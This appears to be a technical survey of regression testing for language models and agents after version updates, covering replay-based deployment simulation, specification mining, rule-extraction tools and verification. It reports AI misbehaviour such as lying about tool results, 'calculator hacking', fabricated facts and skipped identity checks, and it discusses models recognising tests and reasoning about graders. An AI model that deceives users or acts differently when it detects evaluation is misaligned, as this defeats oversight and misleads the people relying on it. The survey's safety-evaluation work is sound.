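Later work supports the finding that confident answers can regress, but how well low confidence predicts regressions depends on the task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether the old model's low confidence in a correct answer predicts that an update will lose it. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, this predictor scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a set of multiple-choice questions in five updates, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on a set of programming tasks. The programming result is imprecise because each update lost only 10 to 17 correct answers. Still, a tester who checked only the old model's uncertain answers would miss many regressions.

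Cacioli ran Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each on 2,000 questions to examine how much a single answer per question can reveal. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points between versions, but repeated sampling identified 425 questions whose chance of a correct answer had changed. A comparison of single answers missed 179 of these (42%). It also flagged 329 changes, but repeated sampling didn't confirm 83 of them (25%).

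Some of the 425 differences are probably due to chance. Cacioli derived a single noise estimate from all the questions, including many that a version always got right or always got wrong, which lowers the estimate. By that estimate, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, they will differ by at least that much in about half of all comparisons.

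### AgentAssay's 86% detection figure

Bhardwaj's framework, published in March 2026, is designed to get more information from each run than whether it passed. It converts a trace into a fingerprint of 14 numbers that describe the agent's behaviour, including how often it used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. This could reveal a change in behaviour before the pass rate falls.

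Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing had 0%. Power normally means the probability of detecting a real change of known size, but Bhardwaj describes no deliberately introduced regression in these experiments and says that experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so the 0% doesn't show that pass-or-fail testing missed a fall in it.

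The fingerprint test reported a difference 86% of the time, but without a known change or a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many of those reports were correct. Comparing two sets of runs from the same unchanged agent would have provided the false-alarm rate. The paper also gives the power as 79% or 80% elsewhere. It reports 94% power for the complete system with no new runs, but also says that detecting a regression requires runs of the new version.

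Other results need similar caution. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than a fixed 100 runs, but every one of those runs passed. According to one of the paper's theorems, the regression test will detect a fall equal to the margin with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But the test also requires the observed fall to be at least as large as the margin. When the true fall equals the margin, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time, so the probability of detection can't be much above 50%.

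Even with a well-validated fingerprint, testers would still need mined properties. If an updated agent skipped the identity check in 1 refund out of 1,000, the average fingerprint would hardly change, and neither would the transition frequencies of a state machine, so the tester would need the rule that requires the check to catch the omission.

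## Which inputs should the updated model be run on?

The choice of inputs limits which regressions a tester can find. The inputs can come from a frozen test suite (a fixed set of prompts), replay (recorded conversations that the updated model continues from some point) or a live trial with real users.

A frozen test suite gives both versions the same cases, so a difference in scores can't come from different inputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends building the suite from a product's core tasks and past failures, and adding a test for each newly discovered way to make the system misbehave. Without these additions, the suite becomes outdated as models and their users change. The suite is also a poor guide to how often failures will happen in practice, because people tend to pick prompts that are difficult or have caused trouble before.

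Replay largely avoids these problems, since recent conversations contain what users ask for, in realistic proportions. A live trial is more realistic still, and can take two forms. In a shadow deployment, the updated model receives live requests while users see only the old model's replies. In a limited rollout, a small share of users get the updated model's replies and are exposed to any faults the earlier tests missed. The developers decide beforehand what would make them stop the rollout.

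Developers can combine these methods. *CARE* (2026), a system for updating customer service agents, first runs each candidate on a frozen test with simulated conversations, then inspects those conversations for failures, and finally compares the candidate with the deployed version online.

### The old model's half of the conversation

One problem with replay is that the updated model takes over at a point in the conversation it might never have reached itself. The old model wrote the assistant's side of each recorded conversation, and the user's messages were responses to what it wrote.

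Suppose a shop's old agent checks a customer's identity and offers a refund, and the customer accepts. If the updated model takes over after the customer's last message, the identity check is already in the record. The updated model can then pay the refund and satisfy the rule "verify comes before every refund", even if it would have skipped the check on its own. To test this rule, the tester has to cut the recording before the check.

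The opposite error is also possible. An updated model that would have declined a dangerous request at the start may be run on a conversation where the assistant appears to have agreed to help. If the model then complies, the tester records a failure that real users would rarely see.

Cutting the recording earlier removes more of the old model's influence, but once the updated model gives a different reply, the customer's next recorded message may no longer make sense. A person or another language model then has to play the customer. A shadow deployment doesn't help with this, because the old model's replies still shape every conversation.

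Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate at which version $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with version $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate at which it misbehaves in real use. Replay measures $r(X \to Y)$, but the tester wants to know $r(X)$.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has measured how far apart these rates are. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

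1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed version, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Let the new version write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
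5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The new version writes only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task.

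Two simpler methods served as baselines for the forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on this set for its launch decisions, but it covers only nine of the categories. The other assumed that the new version would misbehave as often as the old one.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The table counts correct predictions for the nine categories over three updates.

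| Change in real use | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The hard prompts missed six large changes, three of them in extremism. No version failed any of the extremism prompts, so they showed no direction of change. Replay could measure extremism because it counts rare failures in ordinary conversations. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

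OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecast rates, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases when there are 10. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some categories are about a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common categories from rare ones will get a high correlation.

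The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest test, since the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. Replay did no better overall here than assuming nothing would change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Replay beat the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), though Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved their replay software after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts they registered before the release didn't convincingly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

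However, a forecast of "no change" can never alert a tester to a regression, so the tester also needs to know how well replay performed where something did change. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
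| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. A tester who compared that forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

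Seven of the 20 categories became at least about 50% more common with GPT-5.4. The forecast was above GPT-5.2's real rate in only four of those seven, and in two of those four the difference was less than one case per 100,000 replies.

### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

Forecasts can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new version's own, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. The total error is the product of the two:

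$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using the old version's conversations. The second is the effect of the environment, since it compares how a version behaves when replayed on its own conversations with how it behaves in real use. The two effects can partly cancel out.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues replayed it on its own conversations to measure both factors. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected this.

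The old model's replies in the conversation therefore distorted the results less than one might fear. But this result comes from successive versions of one chat product, where the new model wrote only one reply per conversation. It may not hold for an update that adds a major tool or changes what people use the product for.

A tester can estimate the environment's effect before a release by replaying the base version on its own conversations, much as McCamant and Ernst "upgraded" a component to itself. In the harassment category, GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 cases per 100,000 replies in real use but only 37.6 in simulation. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which is almost unchanged from 37.6 but would look like a big improvement if compared with 56.0. The real rate then rose slightly, to 63.4, so comparing the two simulated rates came much closer to the truth. Williams and colleagues used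 such comparisons to predict the direction of changes, and a regression test should likewise replay both versions in the same environment.

The age of the recordings also matters, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one version than between versions, although system prompt updates may explain part of this.

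### Can a model tell a test from real use?

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

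They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about oversight, such as what a grader would want. These signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of runs in tests designed to reveal scheming and 76% of runs in tests designed to reveal cheating.

This is a strong argument for replay, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because the traditional tests included exam questions and coding benchmarks, which are easy to recognise as tests by their format. OpenAI points out that many of its usual safety tests use prompts from real conversations and don't have this problem. A frozen suite made from recorded conversations may therefore be hard to recognise too.

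### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded Codex runs by OpenAI's employees, with GPT-5.4 as the old version and GPT-5.5 as the new one. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services.

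To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. The simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own runs, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

The original run is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a regression is most likely. Some mined properties can still be checked without simulating the tool's response. For example, if the updated agent's first call after the cut is `refund` and no identity check came before it, the agent has already broken the rule requiring one.

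OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts based on internal Codex traffic, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's recordings. Sheahan and Carroll, who co-wrote the study, examined a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). The dataset contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with newer models.

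For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although WildChat's users were talking to much older models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for a decision about a single update.

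WildChat is a poor substitute when the model works as an agent. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report for all eight misalignment categories, including those six. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events.

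Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that may be due to chance. Accuracy suffered more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare what the model told the user with its private reasoning.

A company that runs its own agent has an advantage over these outsiders because it can record its customers' conversations and run both versions on them.

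### What replay shares with specification mining

Deployment Simulation and specification mining both start from the old version's traces. The traces supply the inputs for replay, and in mining they also supply the properties to check. Williams and colleagues used 20 human-named categories rather than mined properties, and graders decided whether each reply belonged to a category.

The automatic search in the third step can find misbehaviour that nobody has named. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran this search in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assumed that the search detects every new kind with at least 10 examples among 700,000 conversations, and the single success with calculator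 hacking is little evidence for that.

Mining might complement this search. Calculator hacking is visible in the tool calls because the browser receives a calculation instead of a search query. If GPT-5 had almost never sent bare calculations to its browser, a miner could have recorded that as a property, and replaying the conversations with GPT-5.1 would have shown a jump in the violation rate. No grader would have had to judge the model's intentions, although a person would still have had to decide whether the change mattered. The tester should replay both versions on conversations that weren't used for mining, to avoid the selection effect.

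### Changing one component of a recorded run

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses replay for a narrower purpose, to turn one recorded failure into a permanent test. The tool records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. A developer can then run some of these steps live with new code, while Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest.

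In one Chronicle example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The agent misreads the amount and orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. Chronicle replays the model's recorded order and runs the new tool live, so the test passes only if the tool blocks the sale.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents and made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see how many the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. A simpler method that replayed every step from the record caught none, because it never ran the changed code. Of the 141 changes the tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the other 31 affected only details that the tests did not check. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but each test covers only the one input that caused the incident.

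To test a retrained model, the tester would run it live with recorded tool results. The six incidents don't show how well this works, because Chawla and Koul replaced the models with fixed responses. Chronicle finds a recorded result by the step's name and how many times that step has occurred. If the updated model makes an extra call, the replay stops with an error. If it only swaps the order of the identity check and the refund, the number of calls stays the same and Chronicle's own check doesn't detect the change, but a mined rule about their order would.

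### Choosing tests by what changed

Running a large suite on an agent is expensive, so testers may want to start with the tests that an update is most likely to have broken. Without a list of changed functions, they have to infer which tests those are from the agent's behaviour. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents on 500 real software problems.

CASPER divides the problems into slices. Within each slice, the old version behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. CASPER measures behaviour from the agent's logs, for example by how much of a run the agent spent testing its code. It then runs the updated version on one to four problems from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely it is that performance on them got worse.

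An update from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of solved problems from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 slices got worse. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure. Also, a slice where the old version solved everything can't improve. Mined properties have the same selection effect, since they are chosen because they held on the old version.

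Across four changes of model or prompt, CASPER's rankings scored 8 to 49% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear. These figures are for the best of 12 variants for each change. For the Claude update, with three problems per slice, the variants scored between 0.37 and 0.52 and a random order scored 0.41, so a tester could have picked a variant that did worse than random.

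Muse and colleagues measured coding success, not safety. With at most four runs per slice, CASPER would almost always miss an agent that had begun to skip an identity check in one of every 100 runs, unless the agent's other behaviour also changed.

### Rare failures

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, and the tester would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its current method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A serious failure could therefore happen many times in a product with hundreds of millions of conversations and never appear in the replay.

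The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the overall rate for the uneven sample. A mined property can help identify those conversations. Suppose 1% of a shop's conversations involve a refund, and the updated agent skips the identity check in 1 refund out of 1,000. The failure then occurs in 1 conversation out of 100,000. A tester who replays conversations at random needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but 3,000 are enough if they all involve refunds.

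Running the updated model on old conversations reveals a failure only if those conversations include the situation that triggers it. If an update gives the agent a new tool, no recording shows what customers will ask it to do with that tool, and no property mined from the old traces covers it. The tester then has to write new test cases or wait for a live trial, and a live trial is also too small to reveal a failure as rare as one in 10 million.

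## Which mined regularities are safety requirements?

After running both versions on suitable inputs, a tester has a list of mined properties that the updated version breaks more often than the base version. Each property is a regularity in what the base version did, whereas a requirement states what the people responsible for the system want it to do.

Let $H$ be the set of properties that the base version kept, $U$ the set that the updated version keeps, and $R$ the current requirements. Comparing the versions yields the properties in $H$ that are missing from $U$:

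$$H \setminus U = \underbrace{(H\cap R)\setminus U}_{\text{regressions}} \;\cup\; \underbrace{(H\setminus R)\setminus U}_{\text{false alarms}}$$

Mining estimates $H$, and runs of the updated version estimate $U$, but $R$ has to come from people. The comparison also can't find requirements that the base version was already breaking, because they aren't in $H$.

### Four kinds of behaviour in one assistant

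*Willful Disobedience* introduces AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions and checks the agent's traces against them. The paper applies it to customer service agents from the tau2-bench benchmark. The table sorts four behaviours of the agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples in the top row come from its 140 traces, and those in the bottom row are invented.

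| | The agent did it consistently | The agent didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The rules require it | check identity before changing an account | keep messages to the customer separate from tool calls |
| The rules don't mention it | list a customer's flights by date | greet the customer by first name |

The identity check is a useful regression test because the rules require it and AgentPex found no case where this agent skipped it. A rise in skipped checks after an update would be a safety regression.

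The agent already breaks one of the prompt's rules. The prompt forbids it to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call, but it did so 449 times, in 128 of the 140 conversations. A miner that allows no exceptions would discard the correct rule at the first violation, and the tester would never see it. A miner that tolerates exceptions, like the one by Ammons and colleagues, could learn the fault as a rule, since 91% of conversations contain it. If an update then fixed the fault, the tester might report the fix as a regression.

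Nobody asked the agent to list flights by date, so flagging a change in the order would normally be a false alarm. But suppose another company's program reads these lists and treats the first flight as the next departure. That program depends on the date order even though no rule requires it, and the agent's traces look the same whether or not the program exists.

Greeting customers by first name is neither required nor regular. A miner that records rates could still track it, but that would add another statistical test for little benefit.

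Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o4-mini would have improved one of these behaviours and worsened another. On the same benchmark, o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, but it changed accounts without the required identity check seven times. If those seven cases came from seven different conversations, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Mined properties could have revealed both changes, but the improvement would have been far more noticeable than the regression, and the tester would have needed the written rules to tell which was which.

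### Recognising an intended change

Programmers usually describe what they meant to change in an update. For a retrained language model, the nearest equivalent may be a published policy such as the Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removed most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to people's preferences.

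A model trained on the new guidance could break many harmless regularities. OpenAI described the earlier guidance as covering things like bullet points and short code snippets. Suppose the base version of the model uses bullet points in 95% of its comparisons and the updated version in 60%. About 20 runs of each version are enough to detect this change, while detecting a rise in skipped identity checks from 0.1% to 1.1% takes about 1,000 runs of each. If a tester sorts the results by statistical significance, formatting changes will come first.

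Linking each mined property to a clause in the policy would remove many of these false alarms. If OpenAI has deleted or rewritten the clause, the change in behaviour is probably intended. If the clause is unchanged, a violation is more likely to be a regression. If no clause covers the property, a person has to decide whether the violation is a regression.

A regression can look like a change of style. Under the new Spec, the model should still approach questions objectively and not adopt a user's point of view just because the user might want to hear it. A tester who dismissed every change of tone as intended could miss a return of sycophancy.

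People also disagree about which rules are merely style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new texts and objects to the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious. He doesn't consider these matters of style. If the next model responded more coldly to a user in distress, one reviewer might call that an intended change and another a regression.

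Some changes to the Spec alter who may override a rule. The Spec assigns each rule a level of authority, and users can explicitly override user-level rules but not root-level ones. Mowshowitz notes that the rule about controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level to user level. Suppose the base version always asked before deleting files that the user hadn't mentioned. If the updated version deletes them without asking, the tester has to check whether the user had told it not to ask. The mined property needs this exception, even though the old traces may not contain an example of it. A rule's level is also a poor measure of its importance, since a user-level rule like this one can prevent serious damage.

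*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A behaviour may therefore change several releases after the clause that governs it, so we can't use the policy's date to predict which release will show the change.

### When a passing test excuses a regression

VART's filter for intended changes drops a rule if any passing test breaks it, so it could hide a safety regression in an AI agent. Suppose a shop's tests check only that the right refund reaches the right account. The updated agent skips the identity check in 1% of refunds but always pays correctly, so it passes every test. Over 500 runs, the chance of at least one skipped check is over 99%, and one is enough for the filter to drop the rule about identity checks. Running more tests would make this even more likely.

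Many tests of agents look only at the outcome. Tau2-bench, for example, gives a perfect score if the database ends up in the right state and the agent tells the customer the right things. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 conversations where the Claude agent had a perfect score. One fault, combining a message with a tool call, accounts for nearly all of these. Only 12 of the agent's 140 conversations avoided it, so at least 46 of the 58 must have contained it. The 83% figure shows how easily outcome tests overlook procedure, but it doesn't measure how often an agent breaks a serious rule and still gets a perfect score.

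*AgentLTL* has a similar example from artificial tasks, where each model had to call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

A stricter filter would dismiss a violation seen in a passing test only if the base version fails that test. A test of deliberately new behaviour should fail on the base version, as the test for products outside the catalogue does in VART's shop example. A test that only checks for crashes passes on both versions, so the filter would not dismiss violations seen in it. The filter can still wrongly dismiss a skipped identity check if the updated agent fixes an arithmetic error in the same run.

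### Tools that start from stated rules

AgentPex takes its requirements from text that people have already written, namely the agent's prompt and tool descriptions. A language model extracts rules about replies, the order of actions, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and permitted arguments. It is instructed to extract only explicit rules. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about order. The model then compares each trace with the rules and scores it from 0 to 100 in each category.

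The researchers evaluated 424 traces from three models and checked small samples by hand. All 13 reported violations they checked were real, 9 of 10 extracted rules fully matched the prompt, and 9 of 10 prompt passages appeared in the extracted rules. These results are encouraging but imprecise, since even with 13 correct reports out of 13, up to about 21% of such reports could be false. The researchers also checked only two traces that AgentPex had judged compliant, so they learned little about the violations it misses.

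AgentPex also checks the agent against a predicted plan, which isn't a stated rule. The language model predicts the steps the agent should take from the customer's request, and AgentPex penalises departures from them. In one conversation, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for not looking them up again afterwards. Looking them up again may be good practice, but the expectation came from the predicted plan, so a tester should keep such expectations separate from the agent's actual rules.

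AgentLTL avoids language models as judges by having people write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of its examples is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

$\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually". In plain words, whenever the agent searches, it must later cite something. The shop's rule about refunds would be

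$$\neg\text{refund}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{verify}$$

which means that no refund may happen until an identity check has happened. A program can detect a violation of this rule as soon as the agent calls `refund`, and can even block the call. The rule about citations has to wait for the end of the conversation, so a replay that produces only one reply can't test it.

Writing such rules takes expertise. For example, AgentLTL's ready-made `Before` condition is false if either call never happens, so using it for the refund rule would count every conversation without a refund as a violation.

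Seven models were tested on 12 kinds of task, and their average compliance, a weighted share of the rules they kept, ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Five of the seven improved when a program blocked forbidden calls and warned the model. The benchmark generates its rules automatically from one correct run of each task, so it may penalise some harmless changes of order. For real products, the researchers expect experts to write the rules, but they don't estimate the cost. They point out that following a harmful procedure perfectly doesn't make it safe.

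AgentScope, a third tool, comes with its properties already defined. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways agents fail, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or ignoring instructions. For each, it defines a "neural invariant", a property that a language model checks. One requires an agent's action to match the purpose the agent stated in the previous step. Outsiders who can't see the model's reasoning may be unable to check this.

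AgentScope's main purpose is to find the step that caused a failure. On 303 traces with inserted faults, it found the exact step in 28 to 31% of cases using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, compared with 2 to 4% for a language model that read the whole trace at once. It named the right type of failure in 42 to 46% of cases, compared with 18 to 21% for the model reading the whole trace. The comparison favours AgentScope somewhat, because Bi and colleagues chose the faults from the same ten types. On a public set of traces from hand-built agents, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than a simpler method that judges one step at a time.

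These numbers don't measure how well AgentScope would work as a regression test. All 303 traces contained a fault, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the tool would raise false alarms on normal conversations. The ten properties are also general. None is specifically about refunds or identity checks, and the one about instructions applies to an agent's final output.

### Combining policies, traces and human review

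Mining and stated rules have complementary weaknesses. Mining misses requirements that the base version breaks, and stated rules miss regularities that nobody thought to write down. A tester could combine them in four steps:

1. A language model extracts rules from the policy, the prompt and the tool descriptions, and a person corrects them.
2. The tester measures how often the base version breaks each rule.
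3. Rules that the base version keeps become regression tests. Rules that it often breaks go on a list of existing faults.
4. A miner looks for further regularities that no rule covers. If an update breaks one, a person decides whether it matters.

The tester has to keep a policy rule even if the base version breaks it, because the failure is a fault in that version. Oca, by contrast, discards any candidate that fails.

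There is some evidence for the separate steps. AgentPex does the extraction and measurement, but it compares three different models rather than successive versions of one. The closest evidence on successive versions is *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 test prompts, written with help from language models, to cover 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response against the Spec and a short description of what compliance means for that prompt.

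| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even GPT-5.4 Thinking broke a stated rule on 13% of the prompts. Properties mined from its traces would omit many of the rules it broke, so the list of existing faults would be long. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from changes made to the Spec after the older models were trained. The fall in compliance from 89% to 87% between the two Thinking models could easily be chance. The tests average fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to show reliably which clauses a new version has begun to break. They cover only text conversations, not agents that use tools.

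Neither AgentPex nor Model Spec Evals tests the last step, so they don't show how many regressions the mined properties would catch that stated rules miss.

AgentPex takes about nine model calls, 139 seconds and 1.9 cents to evaluate a trace, so evaluating 1,000 traces from each version would cost about $38. Human review costs much more. If a person needs five minutes per rule, reviewing the airline agent's 104 rules about replies and order would take nearly nine hours. Guo and Wolfe had at least one researcher review every prompt, and people checked every description of compliance. At five minutes for each prompt and its description, that would take about 50 hours.

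Reviewing 1,000 mined properties at the same pace would take 83 hours. If an update breaks 40 of them and people review only those, the work would take a little over three hours. But they would then have to decide which properties matter just when the developers want to release the update.

The number of reports matters as much as the number of rules. AgentPex counted about three turns per conversation in which the Claude agent combined a message with a tool call, so 1,000 conversations would produce around 3,200 reports of a single known fault. *Willful Disobedience* warns of "alert fatigue" and recommends ranking violations by severity, merging duplicates and showing trends. Even one trace can produce duplicates, because the language model sometimes extracts the same instruction twice, as a rule about replies and as a rule about order. For an upgrade check, one line per rule with both versions'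 violation rates and a few example conversations are usually enough.

Review can also save work on later updates. If a reviewer learns that another company's program relies on flights being listed in date order, the developers can add that ordering to the agent's rules, and testers of later versions can treat it as a requirement.

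## Where does proving mined properties fail for neural networks?

VART filters out overfitted properties by checking them against a program's source code with a model checker. The equivalent tool for a neural network is called a verifier. It tries to prove statements of the form

$$f(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs that matter and $S$ the set of outputs that would break the property. Verifiers have proved such statements for aircraft controllers and image classifiers, but five obstacles stand in the way of doing the same for a retrained chatbot.

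| Obstacle | Would it remain if computers were much faster? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't write down $f$ | yes |
| "Harmful advice" has no formula, so nobody can write down $S$ | yes |
| Nobody can state exactly which conversations belong to $X$ | yes |
| Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the verifier can't recheck only the changed parts | no, it could recheck everything |
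| The search can double with every unit in the network | mostly, because each doubling of speed makes up for only one more unit |

### A network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad -2 \le x \le 3$$

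Suppose all the recorded runs used inputs between 0 and 0.5 and produced outputs in the same range. A miner could then report that y is at most 0.5. This property is overfitted, since x = 1 gives y = 1. The weaker property "y is at most 1" is true, and three cases are enough to prove it.

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x, which is at most 1 |
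| 1 < x ≤ 3 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do.

Now suppose an update changes the network to

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.8\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

A tester who replayed the old inputs would see no difference, because the second unit returns zero for all of them. But for inputs above 1, the output is now 0.2x + 0.8, which reaches 1.4 at x = 3. A verifier would report x = 3 as a counterexample.

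### Why the search grows

Once a verifier has fixed which units are on (returning a positive number) and which are off, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. The difficulty is that n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

The example has three cases instead of four because x − 1 can't be positive when x is negative. With a single input, one layer of n units divides the number line into at most n + 1 ranges. But if each unit has its own input, and every input can be positive or negative, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. When a later layer mixes the units' outputs, the verifier may not be able to handle them one at a time.

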